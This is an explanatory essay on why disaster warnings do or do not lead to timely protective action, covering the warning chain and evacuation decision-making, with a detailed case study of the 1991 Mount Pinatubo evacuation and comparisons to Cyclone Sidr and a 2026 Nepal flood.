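# Disaster and hazard warnings that produced timely protective action

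## Warnings, protective action and the gap between them

A disaster warning is a message about a coming hazard, sent while there is still time to act. Protective action is what people do to reduce the harm before it arrives, such as leaving a flood plain, screening travellers at a border or repairing faulty software. Lead time is the time between the warning and the harm.

At 9:10 a.m. on 26 August 2026, Rajendra Dawadi, the head teacher of a secondary school in Nepal's Trishuli valley, received phone calls warning that a flood was heading downstream. He ordered his roughly 900 pupils to run for higher ground. Ten minutes later the flood hit the school and buried it in debris, according to PreventionWeb's *During Nepal floods, decentralized, community-based warning saved lives* (2026). The coast of Bangladesh had far more notice of Cyclone Sidr, which struck in November 2007 and killed 3,406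 people by the official count. The government began issuing warnings five days before landfall and ordered people to evacuate about 27 hours before. Yet *Hazard Warnings and Compliance with Evacuation Orders* (Paul, 2008) found that someone had left home for a safer place in only a third of 257 surveyed households.

The warning-response gap is the failure to take protective action after a usable warning. Conflict prevention researchers have worried about it for decades. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) uses nearly the same name for it, and *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) identifies the same gap in the slow response to early warnings about COVID-19.

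Whether a warning was usable matters when explaining why nobody acted on it. Meyer and his co-authors studied cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014 and concluded that writers on the subject tend to overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. Many of the warnings they found were vague or hedged. A better warning may be the remedy when nobody acts on a vague one, but inaction after a clear warning is due to the recipients or their circumstances.

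Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, who edited a book of 16 case studies on intelligence warnings, make a similar distinction. Proctor (2025), reviewing the book in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, explains that they call it a Type A failure when an intelligence service does not detect and communicate a threat, and a Type B failure when policymakers hear the warning and do not act. Only Type B is a warning-response gap. The months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine seem to be a clear example. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, American agencies foresaw the likely invasion and its timing and said so publicly, but the policy response did not match the warning's urgency. Other cases are harder to classify because a warning can be accurate and still not persuade, as in a remark Proctor cites that is attributed to Henry Kissinger, "You warned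 me, but you did not convince me."

### The warning chain

A warning goes through eight steps before it protects anyone: detection, interpretation, message, transmission, receipt, belief, decision and action. The Nepal flood disrupted several of these steps within an hour.

Detection means that a person or instrument registers the hazard. The flood immediately knocked out the river sensors near the Chinese border, and Nepal's Department of Hydrology and Meteorology learned of it from a local official's phone call. Interpretation means judging from the observation what will happen, where, and how badly. The department had designed its system, including its text-message templates, for gradual monsoon floods. Binod Parajuli, a forecasting official there, admitted that staff did not know the flood's extent when they sent the early texts.

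A text that reached the riverside town of Bidur asked people along the banks to stay somewhere safe and on high alert. It did not give the size of the flood or the time left before it arrived, and it was in Nepali only, on a route popular with foreign trekkers. The system was also slow to deliver messages. PreventionWeb quotes a resident whose text was sent at 9:35 but arrived at 9:54, at the same time as the flood. That resident had no time to respond, so there was no warning-response gap in this case.

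Whether people receive a warning depends on where they are and what they can hear. Before Cyclone Sidr, volunteers with megaphones spread most of the warnings, though some volunteers had no power or working batteries. In Paul's survey, 78% of household heads had heard the warnings. Of the rest, some were out fishing and some lived where the wind carried the sound away from them. Receiving a warning also includes understanding it. Before the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, townspeople heard that a mudflow might come but did not understand what a mudflow was.

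Only 94 of the 257 respondents, or 37%, said they had trusted the Sidr warning, and of the nine factors Paul tested, trust had the strongest association with evacuation. The interviews took place about three months after the storm, so what people did may have influenced how they remembered their trust. But those who stayed gave specific reasons, and nearly a fifth of them said a false tsunami alarm two months earlier had discouraged them from leaving.

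Someone then has to decide what to do. Nepal's hydrology department may forecast and warn, but it has no legal authority to order an evacuation, and no law requires one in response to a forecast. On 26 August, people like Dawadi had to decide. Finally, people need somewhere to go. Among the households that stayed put for Sidr, 27% had no shelter in their area, and about 17% set out for a shelter but had to turn back, often because it was already full.

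Modest losses at each link of the warning chain compound into a large one. In a hypothetical flood warning with eight links that each work 90% of the time, 90% of the possible protection remains after detection, 81% after interpretation, and 43% (0.9⁸) after the eighth link. More than half of the people are still in the flood's path, even though no link performed badly. Making one link perfect raises the total only to 48%, whereas raising all eight to 95% brings it to 66%. If belief drops to 50% while the other seven links stay at 90%, only 24% of people get out.

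The average combines two kinds of failure. Detection, interpretation, message and transmission tend to fail for everyone at once, while the later links fail person by person. With the same invented numbers, at least one early link breaks in about a third of floods (1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%), and nobody receives a warning. In the other two-thirds, about two people in three reach safety. The multiplication also treats the links as independent, but in practice the same poor household may own no radio and live far from a shelter. When failures overlap like this, more people reach safety than the multiplication implies.

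The links between a warning and protective action cause delays as well as leaving some people out. Evacuation orders for Cyclone Sidr went out about 27 hours before landfall, but nearly 60% of the respondents who heard a warning heard it only about two hours before landfall.

The gap between hearing a warning and acting on it matters for how governments spend their money. Cell broadcast, which sends an alert to every phone in an area within seconds, would fix the transmission problem at low cost. *Analysis-Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) reports a United Nations estimate that extending it to every country and maintaining it for three years would cost $500 million. In Bangladesh, however, better transmission was followed by only a small rise in evacuation. About 60% of respondents in a survey after the country's 1991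 cyclone had heard a warning, and 30.5% of households evacuated. For Cyclone Sidr, the figures were 78% and 33%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different stretches of coast.

In a worldwide 2025 poll, 80% of people who had lived through a disaster in the previous five years said they had received at least one warning. But in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, fewer than half of those who received a warning were able to act on it, compared with three-quarters in upper-middle-income countries. In Central and Western Africa, only 47% had received any warning. If fewer than half of those people could act on it, as in poorer countries overall, then fewer than a quarter of people who lived through a disaster in the region had a warning they could act on.

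### How people decide after a warning

The best-developed account of the later links is Lindell and Perry's (2012) *The Protective Action Decision Model*, which draws on several decades of research into floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions and chemical accidents. The model starts with three steps that happen largely outside conscious thought, in which a person receives the information, pays attention to it and understands it. The people of Saragosa, Texas, did not receive tornado warnings broadcast on an English-language radio station because they were listening to Spanish-language stations. Besides receiving official messages, people watch the sky and notice when their neighbours start packing their cars.

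A person who receives a warning then faces five questions: Is there a real threat? Do I need to protect myself? What could I do? Which of those options is best? Do I have to do it now? The official who issues the warning may think only of the first question, but the person can get stuck at any of them.

People try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal despite evidence that they are not, which makes a threat hard to accept. They must also believe that it could harm them personally before they act. Chandani Bhandari, a researcher at the University of Geneva, said of Nepal's generic texts that people often read such messages and think nothing will happen to them. One of Paul's respondents had assumed that Sidr would turn west and hit India, and later called this wishful thinking.

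People also need to be able to act on a warning. An evacuation plan needs at least a destination, a route and a means of transport, but official advice often leaves these out. Before Sidr, some volunteers told residents to seek safer shelter without saying where it was. How far effort deters people is uncertain. In the studies that Lindell and Perry reviewed, the cost and effort of a long-term precaution had only a small and statistically insignificant relation to whether people took it, though most of those precautions were cheap. Distance does seem to matter when people evacuate on foot in a storm, as 52% of households within a mile of a cyclone shelter evacuated, compared with 8% of those farther away.

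Even people who know how to protect themselves put it off, because it takes time and money they would rather spend on other things. Hurricane evacuees often wait until the last minute and forget that bad weather and heavy traffic will slow them down. Six villagers in Paul's survey did not set out for a shelter until the water was in their courtyard, and they could not get there.

When people cannot answer one of the questions, they look for more information, usually from a different source and channel. Outsiders can mistake this search for stubbornness. Lindell and Perry conclude that poor responses come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking, and that panic is rare. Confirmation may make people more likely to comply, but seeking it uses up lead time, and an ambiguous warning can keep them searching until it is too late to leave. People obey at once, without seeking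 confirmation, when the source has enough credibility or power. That presumably explains why Dawadi's school evacuated so quickly, since the 900 pupils had only to do what the head teacher told them and did not need to be convinced about a flood.

People who have firmly decided to leave may still not do so if the family has no car, or if its members are in different places and will not leave without each other. The model describes typical behaviour, and Lindell and Perry say that few people go through every step in order. They are also not sure that its main factors (how people see the threat, the available actions and the authorities) explain enough of the variation in who takes precautions.

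### What counts as a successful warning

Most research on warnings has been about failures. Rose McDermott and Uri Bar-Joseph complained about this in intelligence case studies in 2017, and Proctor welcomes a book that includes successes. Studying only failures cannot show which conditions matter, because a condition present in every failure may also have been present in every success.

A warning counts as a success here if people acted on it before the harm arrived and doing so reduced the harm that would otherwise have occurred. This test is stricter than the usual ones. In *Bridging the early warning to action gap requires building resilience at home* (2026), the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) judges warnings by whether people could use them to protect themselves, rather than by how many were sent or received. But people can use a warning to move and turn out to have been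 in no danger, which would not count as a success here.

Records and interviews can usually establish that a warning went out and that people moved. Whether moving reduced the harm depends on the counterfactual baseline, the harm that would have occurred without the warning, which nobody observes. Suppose N people live in a danger zone. A fraction e leave after the warning, a fraction b would have left in time without it, and a fraction p of those who stay die. The warning then saves N × p × (e − b) lives.

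If 60% of a town's 10,000 residents leave after a flood warning, and the death rate among those who stay is one in ten, the warning saved 600 lives only if nobody would have left without it. If 20% of residents would have fled anyway at the sight of rising water, it saved 400. If the flood would also have killed only one in twenty of those who stayed, it saved 200. A headcount at the shelters gives the share who left (e), but not the share who would have left without a warning (b) or the death rate among those who stay (p).

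Some people leave without a warning, or at least suspect danger. Several of Paul's respondents who had heard no announcement suspected a cyclone from the darkening sky and violent wind, though none of them imagined its strength. The obvious place to estimate p is a community that nobody warned. Char Khali, a village in the Patuakhali district, had a cyclone shelter at its centre, but no volunteer or official announced the danger and nobody used the shelter. Of the village's 1,043 people, 74 died, about 7%. Paul thought that early warnings could probably have saved most of them. That may overstate the benefit of warnings, since only about half of the surveyed households within a mile of a shelter evacuated. The death rate in one village also can't be assumed for another, where the surge may be lower or the houses stronger.

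Comparisons between countries also make it hard to isolate the effect of warnings. *UN Report Links More Comprehensive Warning Systems to Lower Disaster Mortality* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a United Nations assessment that links fuller warning systems with fewer deaths. But countries that can afford a full warning system can usually also afford solid houses and good roads, which account for some of the difference. Comparing one disaster with an earlier one in the same place avoids part of this problem, but storms differ. If a cyclone weakens at the last moment, the death toll will be low even if the evacuation saved hardly anyone. A half-failed evacuation before a severe cyclone may save thousands and still leave a higher death toll.

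### Four proposed conditions

Four conditions recur in explanations of why some warnings succeed. Clear ownership means that a named person or body has the duty and the power to act on a warning, which Nepal's forecasters did not have. Precedent means that people remember an earlier disaster of the same kind, or have built institutions around it, so they find the next warning easier to believe. Escalating signals are precursors (observable changes that tend to come before a hazardous event) that grow stronger or more frequent as the event approaches, which helps people judge whether they must act now. Cheap action means that protective action costs little relative to the loss it would prevent, known as a low cost-loss ratio.

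## Escalating signals: the evacuation around Mount Pinatubo in 1991

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, on 15 June 1991 was the largest anywhere in more than half a century. Warning signs had begun about three months earlier. They held fairly steady until the end of May and then escalated quickly, and scientists raised the public alert level from 2 to 5 in five days. More than 60,000 people left before the main eruption.

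Before 1991, Pinatubo had not erupted for about 500 years, and it was missing from the Smithsonian Institution's catalogue of active volcanoes. John Ewert, a geologist on the American team that came to help, told Eos in 2016 that one of the team's biggest challenges was convincing people that it was a volcano. About 20,000 Aeta, an indigenous people, lived on and around the mountain, and about 500,000 people lived in the towns and villages on the plains below. Clark, a large American air base, lay within 25 km of the summit.

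### The reports of August 1990 and April 1991

On 16 July 1990 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck about 100 km northeast of Pinatubo. In early August a group of Aeta villagers, led by the missionary Sister Emma Fondevilla, told the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) about rumbling sounds, cracks in the ground and a landslide high on the mountain. PHIVOLCS sent a team, which found steam rising where it had long done so and attributed the landslide to aftershocks and heavy rain. A memo to the provincial governor dated 6 August described the phenomenon as "not related with any volcanic activity".

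*Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* (Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, 1996), the main account by the scientists involved, leaves open whether the team was right and adds that residents went on feeling earthquakes for weeks after the team had left. *Overview of the Eruptions* (Wolfe and Hoblitt) suggests with hindsight that the cracks and steam may have marked the volcano's reawakening. But a recent large earthquake could explain everything the villagers had described, and nobody had instruments on the mountain to show otherwise. The villagers' report was accurate, but it is hard to call it a usable warning of an eruption ten months later.

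Villagers on the northwest side began to feel earthquakes again on 15 March 1991. On the afternoon of 2 April, steam explosions opened a line of vents 1.5 km long across the upper north slope, stripped the vegetation from several square kilometres and dusted villages 10 km away with ash. Sister Emma went back to PHIVOLCS with a group of villagers, on 3 April by most accounts. This time PHIVOLCS flew over the volcano and then set up a seismograph 7 km from the summit. The instrument recorded 223 small earthquakes in its first day, according to *The West-Side Story* by Sabit, Pigtain and de la Cruz, who watched the volcano from the west.

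On 7 April PHIVOLCS recommended that everyone within 10 km of the summit leave, although it did not yet know whether magma or only hot groundwater had caused the explosions. About 5,000 Aeta moved into camps, but some went home over the following weeks when the situation did not worsen.

PHIVOLCS had few instruments to spare, because Taal, a volcano close to Manila, was also restless, and asked for help from the US Geological Survey (USGS), which had a mobile team for such emergencies. The American aid agency that had to approve the trip did not support it at first and approved it only after two weeks and the US ambassador's intervention. The team arrived on 23 April and set up a joint observatory with PHIVOLCS at Clark.

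### How scientists ruled out harmless causes

The joint team considered three explanations for the unrest: boiling groundwater, a fault slipping after the 1990 earthquake, or rising magma. Only rising magma threatened a large eruption. If groundwater was the cause, all the earthquakes should be shallow and the vents should emit little sulfur dioxide, since the sulfur would probably come out as hydrogen sulfide instead. If a fault was the cause, the earthquakes might all lie away from the volcano, again with little or no sulfur dioxide. Magma could produce small earthquakes at various depths, with or without sulfur dioxide.

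By 7 May a network of radio-linked seismometers was locating earthquakes almost as they happened. Most clustered between 2 and 6 km deep, about 5 km from the summit. They were too deep for boiling groundwater to have caused them, but they coincided with a zone of young faults, so the team could not rule out a slipping fault as the cause.

Sulfur dioxide emissions from Pinatubo rose tenfold in May 1991, from 490 tonnes per day on 13 May to 5,020 on 28 May, according to *Monitoring Sulfur Dioxide Emission at Mount Pinatubo* by Daag, Tubianosa and colleagues. The team flew a spectrometer beneath the volcano's plume to measure how much ultraviolet light the gas absorbed, then added up the readings across the plume and multiplied by the wind speed. The rise was uneven, with a dip to 1,160 tonnes on 24 May. Estimates made in light winds could be off by 50 to 100%, but an error of that size is too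 small to explain a tenfold increase.

The scientists took the first gas measurement as evidence of magma and the increase in gas as evidence that the magma was rising. They later recognised that the gas might have increased because the volcano was boiling away the groundwater that had been absorbing it. That explanation is also compatible with rising magma.

Without the gas data, they might have reached the opposite conclusion. On 19 May an overseas colleague who had analysed only the earthquake recordings advised by fax that the swarm was "not very dangerous" but needed close watching. Punongbayan and colleagues set the advice aside. They thought it could have been disastrous on its own in the Philippines, where people often defer to foreign experts.

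The sulfur dioxide did not show whether an eruption would happen or how large it would be. Etna in Italy and Galeras in Colombia have emitted about 5,000 tonnes a day, and no large explosive eruption followed. Taal released 9,391 tonnes in a day in June 2023 while its alert stayed at Level 1, according to GMA News' *Taal Volcano sulfur dioxide emission up, says PHIVOLCS*.

Gas emission then fell to 1,760 tonnes on 30 May and 260 on 5 June. From about 1 June, a second cluster of earthquakes developed directly beneath the steam vents, at depths of up to 5 km. The team concluded that stiff magma had probably blocked the cracks through which gas had been escaping, which would mean that pressure was building. Without the earthquakes, the drop in emission could have looked like a sign that the volcano was calming down. By 10 June, emission had jumped to more than 13,000 tonnes.

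Between May and early June, the earthquakes at Pinatubo changed in size, type and location, but their number hardly changed. The daily counts that Sabit and colleagues list for the station nearest the summit average about 76 both in May and in the first six days of June. Harlow, Power and colleagues, in *Precursory Seismicity and Forecasting of the June 15, 1991, Eruption*, call the whole period up to 31 May "metastable". A layperson watching only the earthquake counts or only the gas would have seen no escalation in the first days of June.

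The scientists also missed a strong signal. White reports in *Precursory Deep Long-Period Earthquakes at Mount Pinatubo* that about 600 unusually deep earthquakes occurred beneath Pinatubo in late May and early June, more than anyone had previously reported from all volcanoes of its type combined. These earthquakes suggested that magma was rising from depth, but nobody found them in the records until after the eruption.

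### The alert levels

The scientists decided early on that they could not promise to predict an eruption, because they knew nothing about what had preceded Pinatubo's earlier eruptions and nobody had ever closely monitored the build-up to an eruption as large as those in its geological record. They could, however, describe how serious the unrest had become. On 13 May they introduced a public scale of danger with five numbered alert levels, to which officials could tie prepared actions.

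| Alert level | What scientists observe | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| None | Quiet | No eruption in the foreseeable future |
| 1 | Low-level earthquakes or other unrest | Magma, a fault or groundwater is disturbed; no eruption imminent |
| 2 | Moderate unrest, with evidence that magma is involved | Magma is probably intruding and could eventually lead to an eruption |
| 3 | High and increasing unrest, such as accelerating swelling of the ground and stronger steam and gas emission | If the trend continues, an eruption is possible within two weeks |
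| 4 | Intense unrest, including continuous tremor or many low-frequency earthquakes | An eruption is possible within 24 hours |
| 5 | Eruption in progress | Eruption in progress |

The alert started at Level 2. Civil defence offices, the two American bases and the Philippine military began writing contingency plans loosely based on the levels. Officials often missed the scheme's details, but they understood that Level 3 meant urgent preparation and Level 4 meant evacuation for people near the volcano, so they could act without understanding the science.

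Under the scheme, scientists also had to wait before lowering the alert level, because earthquakes sometimes die away shortly before an eruption. This happens when the magma no longer has to break rock to reach the surface or has temporarily become too stiff to move. The wait was a week to go from Level 4 to Level 3 and 72 hours to go from Level 3 to Level 2.

Only PHIVOLCS director Raymundo Punongbayan could set the alert level. The scientists worked on two sides of the volcano and in Quezon City, and they did not all have the same information at the same time. If each group had been able to announce a level, the public might have heard two different ones at once. Authority over evacuations was less clear. Mayors and provincial governors had the main say, but the volcano stood where three provinces met, and two of the three governorships were in dispute. Punongbayan and colleagues found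 that the official channels worked, but slowly.

People misunderstood the scheme's wording from the start. Scientists used "Eruption possible within 2 weeks" to mean that they could no longer rule out an eruption in that period. Journalists and residents first thought the volcano would erupt in exactly two weeks and then, after a correction, that it would definitely erupt within two weeks.

### The map, the probability tree and the video

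People can learn from a rising alert level when to worry, but not where the danger is or what it looks like. During May the team tried to explain both.

The scientists built a hazard map from the remains of past eruptions. Hurried fieldwork and new radiocarbon dates showed large explosive eruptions about 500, 3,000 and 5,500 years ago. These eruptions sent pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot ash and gas, as far as about 20 km from the summit. The scientists combined all these deposits into a single worst case and added a buffer of 1 to 2 km. They did not know whether Pinatubo would erupt, but they told officials that if it did, the eruption would almost certainly be big. Provincial officials received the map from 23 May as a photocopied sketch with question marks on it, and President Corazon Aquino received a neater version the same day. A newspaper also printed the map, but few people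 noticed it.

The team also drew a probability tree for the head of civil defence and the commanders at Clark. It split the question of whether pyroclastic flows would hit the volcano's east side within a year into a chain of smaller questions, each with a rough probability. As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that magma is rising, a 50% chance that it then erupts, a 60% chance that the eruption is large and a 50% chance that the flows go east. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12%. The tree let officials see which step was most uncertain, but its numbers were subjective and made the scientists look better informed than they were. Punongbayan and colleagues do not know whether it influenced any decision.

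A video seems to have done more to convince people of the danger. The French volcanologist Maurice Krafft made it after mudflows from Nevado del Ruiz killed more than 23,000 people in Colombia in 1985. It showed what ash flows, ash falls and mudflows do to people and houses. The scientists at Pinatubo showed parts of it to everyone from the president to village residents and left about 50 copies behind. Viewers typically reacted with shock and disbelief, but the video gradually persuaded some sceptics. The scientists were so worried about overstating the danger that they allowed only one short, early segment on television, a decision they later regretted.

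The team had reason to worry about its credibility. Some people suspected it of seeking headlines, grabbing land, spying on the guerrillas who controlled the upper slopes, or favouring the Americans, who were then negotiating to renew the leases on their bases. Officials from Angeles City did not attend a briefing arranged for 27 May. The team finished its basic set of data and advice only a few days before the unrest began to escalate on 3 June.

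### From Level 3 to Level 5

| Date | Alert level | Evacuation radius | People who had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | No scheme yet | 10 km | About 5,000 |
| 5 June | 3 | 10 km | About 10,000 more moved to camps, including some who had gone home |
| 7 June | 4 | 20 km on the west side | Not reported |
| 9 June | 5 | 20 km on all sides | About 25,000 |
| 14 June | 5 | 30 km | About 60,000 to 65,000, including Clark |
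| 15 June, 8 p.m. | 5 | 40 km | Not reported |

The dates follow Punongbayan and colleagues; other accounts differ by up to two days on when the 20 km and 30 km zones began.

The scientists discussed going to Level 3 on the evening of 3 June but held back because the volcano had been "teasing" them for weeks. Two days later they had stronger earthquake activity, more ash and the sudden drop in gas. They also had a report, which turned out to be false, that a spine of lava had appeared. PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 3 and said it might have to lower the level again.

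On 7 June the earthquakes intensified and a column of steam and ash rose 7 to 8 km. A tiltmeter, which measures the slope of the ground, showed the volcano's upper flank swelling. According to *Ground Deformation Prior to the 1991 Eruptions of Mount Pinatubo*, by Ewert, Lockhart and colleagues, the tilt and earthquake data together led to the conclusion that magma was at or near the surface. PHIVOLCS declared Level 4, and the next morning observers confirmed a small dome of fresh lava. But 24 hours passed without an explosion, and journalists complained that the prediction had been wrong. One military commander thought Level 4 gave him 24 hours to evacuate Clark.

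On the afternoon of 9 June, observers 22 km west of the summit saw billowing clouds of ash pour down the valleys. They took the clouds for pyroclastic flows, and PHIVOLCS raised the alert to Level 5. Later flights showed that the clouds had moved slowly and left only a thin layer of ash.

The US Air Force evacuated about 14,500 personnel and dependants from Clark on 10 June, driving them in convoy to the naval station at Subic Bay. Leaving was politically awkward while the two governments were negotiating over the bases, and the mayor of Angeles City accused the Americans of overreacting. The base was easier to evacuate than a village because its commanders could give orders and had vehicles and a destination. American scientists had also shown the Krafft video to senior commanders in Hawaii to get approval for an evacuation if one became necessary.

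The first large explosion came at 8:51 a.m. on 12 June, in clear weather, and sent ash at least 19 km into the sky. More explosions followed over the next three days, with the intervals shortening towards the end. The main eruption began at 1:42 p.m. on 15 June and lasted about nine hours. Pyroclastic flows reached 12 to 16 km from the vent and covered about 400 square kilometres. Everyone but a handful of people who refused to go had left the area the team had marked as at risk from pyroclastic flows.

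The evacuation zones were much cruder than the hazard map. PHIVOLCS traditionally used circles, and a regional civil defence director said that a boundary drawn with a pencil on a string would be the easiest to understand and carry out. Circles were also easy to enlarge. But they included people who would have done better to stay and clear ash from their roofs, and transport ran short for others who were in real danger. The 30 km circle contained perhaps 400,000 people, according to Newhall in Eos, so most of them cannot have left before the main eruption. The 40 km recommendation came more than six hours after that eruption began, too late to be an advance warning, though Punongbayan and colleagues believe it saved some lives by getting people out of houses that might have collapsed.

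### Who left and who waited

Within a month of the June eruptions, PHIVOLCS staff and local teachers surveyed 234 residents of the evacuation zones. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports that 71% knew of the coming eruption before the alert rose to Level 5 on 9 June, and 82% knew by the first large explosion three days later. Evacuation orders reached 86% of those surveyed. Nearly all of the others lived between 20 and 40 km from the volcano, where orders came only at the end. Of those who received an order, 30% got it two or more days after officials issued it.

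Of the 234 respondents, 58% left when and as officials advised, and another 11% left before receiving an order or without one. Another 23% delayed, and 6% evacuated selectively, for example by sending away the women, children and elderly while the men stayed. All but five respondents eventually left. By comparison, someone left home before Cyclone Sidr in only a third of surveyed households. But people near Pinatubo had days or weeks to change their minds, and the count of those who left includes people who fled during the eruptions. The survey missed anyone who died, but Tayag and colleagues consider that bias insignificant because the dead were a very small share of those at risk.

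Some people waited because they thought the eruption would be too weak to reach them. An Aeta leader reasoned that the April explosion must have been small because nobody in his village had heard it. Others had no transport and could not walk far, and some trusted their god, Apo Namalyari, to protect them.

Leaving was expensive for many people. It was harvest time, and the governor of Zambales province said some men may have stayed to bring in crops so they could repay bank loans. One man who stayed to watch his farm and water buffalo told a reporter that his family would die without the animals. These people may have understood the danger, but they were weighing an uncertain eruption against the certain loss of their livelihood.

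Small obstacles could also be fatal. On 15 June, one group of Aeta agreed to leave on chartered buses but could not read the signs showing which village each bus was for. They boarded the wrong bus twice and were so embarrassed that they went back up the mountain to shelter in caves. A pastor persuaded residents of another settlement, Lomboy, to leave, but they put it off until the morning, and pyroclastic flows buried the caves where they spent the night.

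People responded best in villages where LAKAS, an Aeta people's organisation, was active. Every respondent there received the warning, and all but one old man evacuated promptly. PHIVOLCS had explained the hazards to them in person and shown them the Krafft video. LAKAS members were also among those who reported the April explosions, so they may have been more willing than others to believe the warning. The survey cannot separate the effect of the organisation from that of the video.

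### Deaths and lives saved

Punongbayan and colleagues put the death toll from the eruption at 200 to 300, Eos reported more than 350, and Newhall has since given a figure of about 400. Most of the victims died under collapsing roofs. Typhoon Yunya passed close to the volcano during the main eruption, and its rain soaked the falling ash and made it much heavier.

The deaths from collapsing roofs were partly a failure of the warnings. The hazard map had shown ash falling across the region, but the scientists admit that they treated ash more as a nuisance than as a deadly hazard. On 14 June they warned that the typhoon would blow ash in unexpected directions, but few of their warnings mentioned the weight of wet ash. Better warnings might not have helped much, because roofs had to be cleared as the ash fell, and nobody wanted to be on a roof during a typhoon with lightning and heavy ashfall.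 Many people had also taken refuge in large buildings, whose wide roofs were more likely to collapse.

USGS and PHIVOLCS estimate that the forecasts saved between 5,000 and 20,000 lives. USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) gives the range without a calculation, but the formula for lives saved, N × p × (e − b), gives an idea of what it implies. For the 20,000 Aeta highlanders alone (N), the death rate among those who stayed (p) would have been close to 1, because the eruption devastated their villages. The share who left (e) was also close to 1, because all but about 20 did. The warnings then saved about 20,000 lives if nobody would have left without them (b = 0), and about 5,000 if three-quarters would have (b = 0.75).

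The share who would have left anyway (b) is hard to estimate. USGS thinks that some highlanders might have left on their own because of the steam blasts and earthquakes but that most would have stayed, which would make 5,000 a cautious figure. However, the explosions of 12 to 14 June would surely have driven out many people even without a warning. About 25,000 people, most of them Aeta, had left by 9 June, before those explosions. Without the forecasts, some of them would presumably have fled when the explosions began, so the forecasts did not save those lives.

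USGS estimates that forecasting and evacuation cost about $56 million in total, including earlier research, and saved at least $250 million in property, roughly four and a half times as much. Most of that property was military equipment and commercial aircraft. Protective action cost the United States and the airlines little relative to the losses it prevented, but this was not true for an Aeta farmer with a crop in the ground. That difference may explain why the Air Force left in a day while some farmers were still refusing to go on 11 June.

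### How the evacuation could have failed

The same USGS document says that the low death toll was "not due to good luck". Chris Newhall, who co-wrote it and had led early efforts to explain Pinatubo's hazards to the public, later reviewed the many ways the evacuation could have failed. In *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't*, Newhall (2021) still gives most of the credit to the forecasts and the people behind them, but he also finds that a good deal of luck was involved.

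The evacuation succeeded partly because of timing. If Taal had erupted in early 1991, PHIVOLCS would have had little attention left for Pinatubo. If Sister Emma and the villagers had not gone promptly to Manila, the scientists would have lost days or even weeks. That time mattered because they were still trying to persuade officials to act in the last days before the eruption.

Until the end of May, the rising magma could still have stalled underground, as it does at some volcanoes. If it had, the scientists would have had the same evidence and given the same advice, but the April evacuation and the weeks of alarm would have seemed unnecessary. Newhall expected that he would then have been blamed for wasting much of his programme's budget. The June eruption alone therefore does not show how well the team judged the situation in May.

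More people might have died if the director, Punongbayan, had been more cautious. He simplified the science and left out much of the uncertainty because he thought Filipinos expected scientists to know the answer. Colleagues in the field sometimes felt that he was claiming more than they knew, and some thought Level 5 was premature. They were right in that the scientists had meant Level 5 for large explosive eruptions, and the first of these came three days later. The sighting that prompted the alert was also wrong. Yet Level 5 triggered wider evacuations and gave people several more days to leave. If the volcano had gone quiet, Punongbayan could have lost his job, as a Philippine weather forecaster had for a smaller error. Giving one person control of the alert level kept the message consistent, but it made the outcome depend on how much risk that person would take.

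The explosions of 12 June were probably the most important piece of luck. They were large enough to frighten people but small enough to spare most of them, and they were visible in clear weather. Newhall thinks that they convinced most of the remaining sceptics, and that more Aeta would have died if Pinatubo had gone straight to its main eruption. Evacuations were still under way on 14 June and early on the 15th. On 2 June, Richard Hoblitt, one of the American scientists, had raised the concern that the alert scheme made no allowance for an eruption with little or no further warning.

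The 1991 eruption was small for Pinatubo. It left 8 to 10 cubic kilometres of deposits, compared with 10 to 15 from an eruption about 5,000 years ago and around 25 from one about 81,000 years ago. Later sediment had buried the outer edges of the older flows, so the team set its "worst case" too small and discovered this only afterwards. The hazard map matched the 1991 eruption closely partly because that eruption was one of the volcano's smaller ones. Newhall estimates that a repeat of one of the larger eruptions might have killed as many as several hundred thousand people.

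These are one participant's judgements, without probabilities, but USGS's *FIRE and MUD*, the collection of studies on the eruption, also acknowledges that luck played a role and names the same two factors, the moderate explosions and the limited size of the main eruption. Some of the luck was bad, since far fewer people would have died without the typhoon. *FIRE and MUD* adds that the most diagnostic signs all came within ten days in early June. Ten days was enough because the alert scheme, the map and the first evacuation plans already existed. Punongbayan and colleagues wrote that "Pinatubo almost overtook us," and the scientists would probably have been too late if they had waited for the signals to escalate before preparing the scheme, map and plans.

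### The alert levels in 1992

In July 1992 a new lava dome began to grow in the crater. None of the scientists expected a repeat of 1991, but the dome was technically an eruption, and on 14 July PHIVOLCS raised the alert directly from Level 3 to Level 5. It kept the danger zone at 10 km.

Many people had learned a different meaning for Level 5 the year before. One municipal council assumed that an eruption like that of 12 June 1991 was coming, so it ordered villages between 10 and 20 km from the volcano to evacuate and sent vehicles. A popular radio announcer had already told listeners to expect an eruption within 72 hours, wrongly attributing the forecast to PHIVOLCS. In a second survey, of 130 households in the 10 to 20 km zone, 8% said they had received an evacuation order, though no one in that zone should have. One community about 15 km from the summit, trusting again in Apo Namalyari,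 refused to follow the mistaken order and came to no harm.

PHIVOLCS kept the alert at Level 5 for almost five months while residents could see no eruption. Punongbayan and colleagues think this probably reduced the credibility they had earned in 1991. The alert scheme had no good way to describe a long, quiet eruption because its designers built it for the lead-up to a large explosion.

On 9 December 1992 PHIVOLCS revised the scheme and lowered the alert to Level 2. Dome growth and small explosions now called for Level 4, and Level 5 applied only to hazardous explosive eruptions. The time windows changed from "within 2 weeks" to "within days to weeks" and from "within 24 hours" to "within hours to days". The revised scheme still included no guidance on what people should do at each level. Tayag and colleagues suggested either matching the levels to danger zones, which would be difficult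 because eruptions vary so much, or deliberately keeping levels and zones separate, so that a higher level would not automatically mean a wider evacuation.

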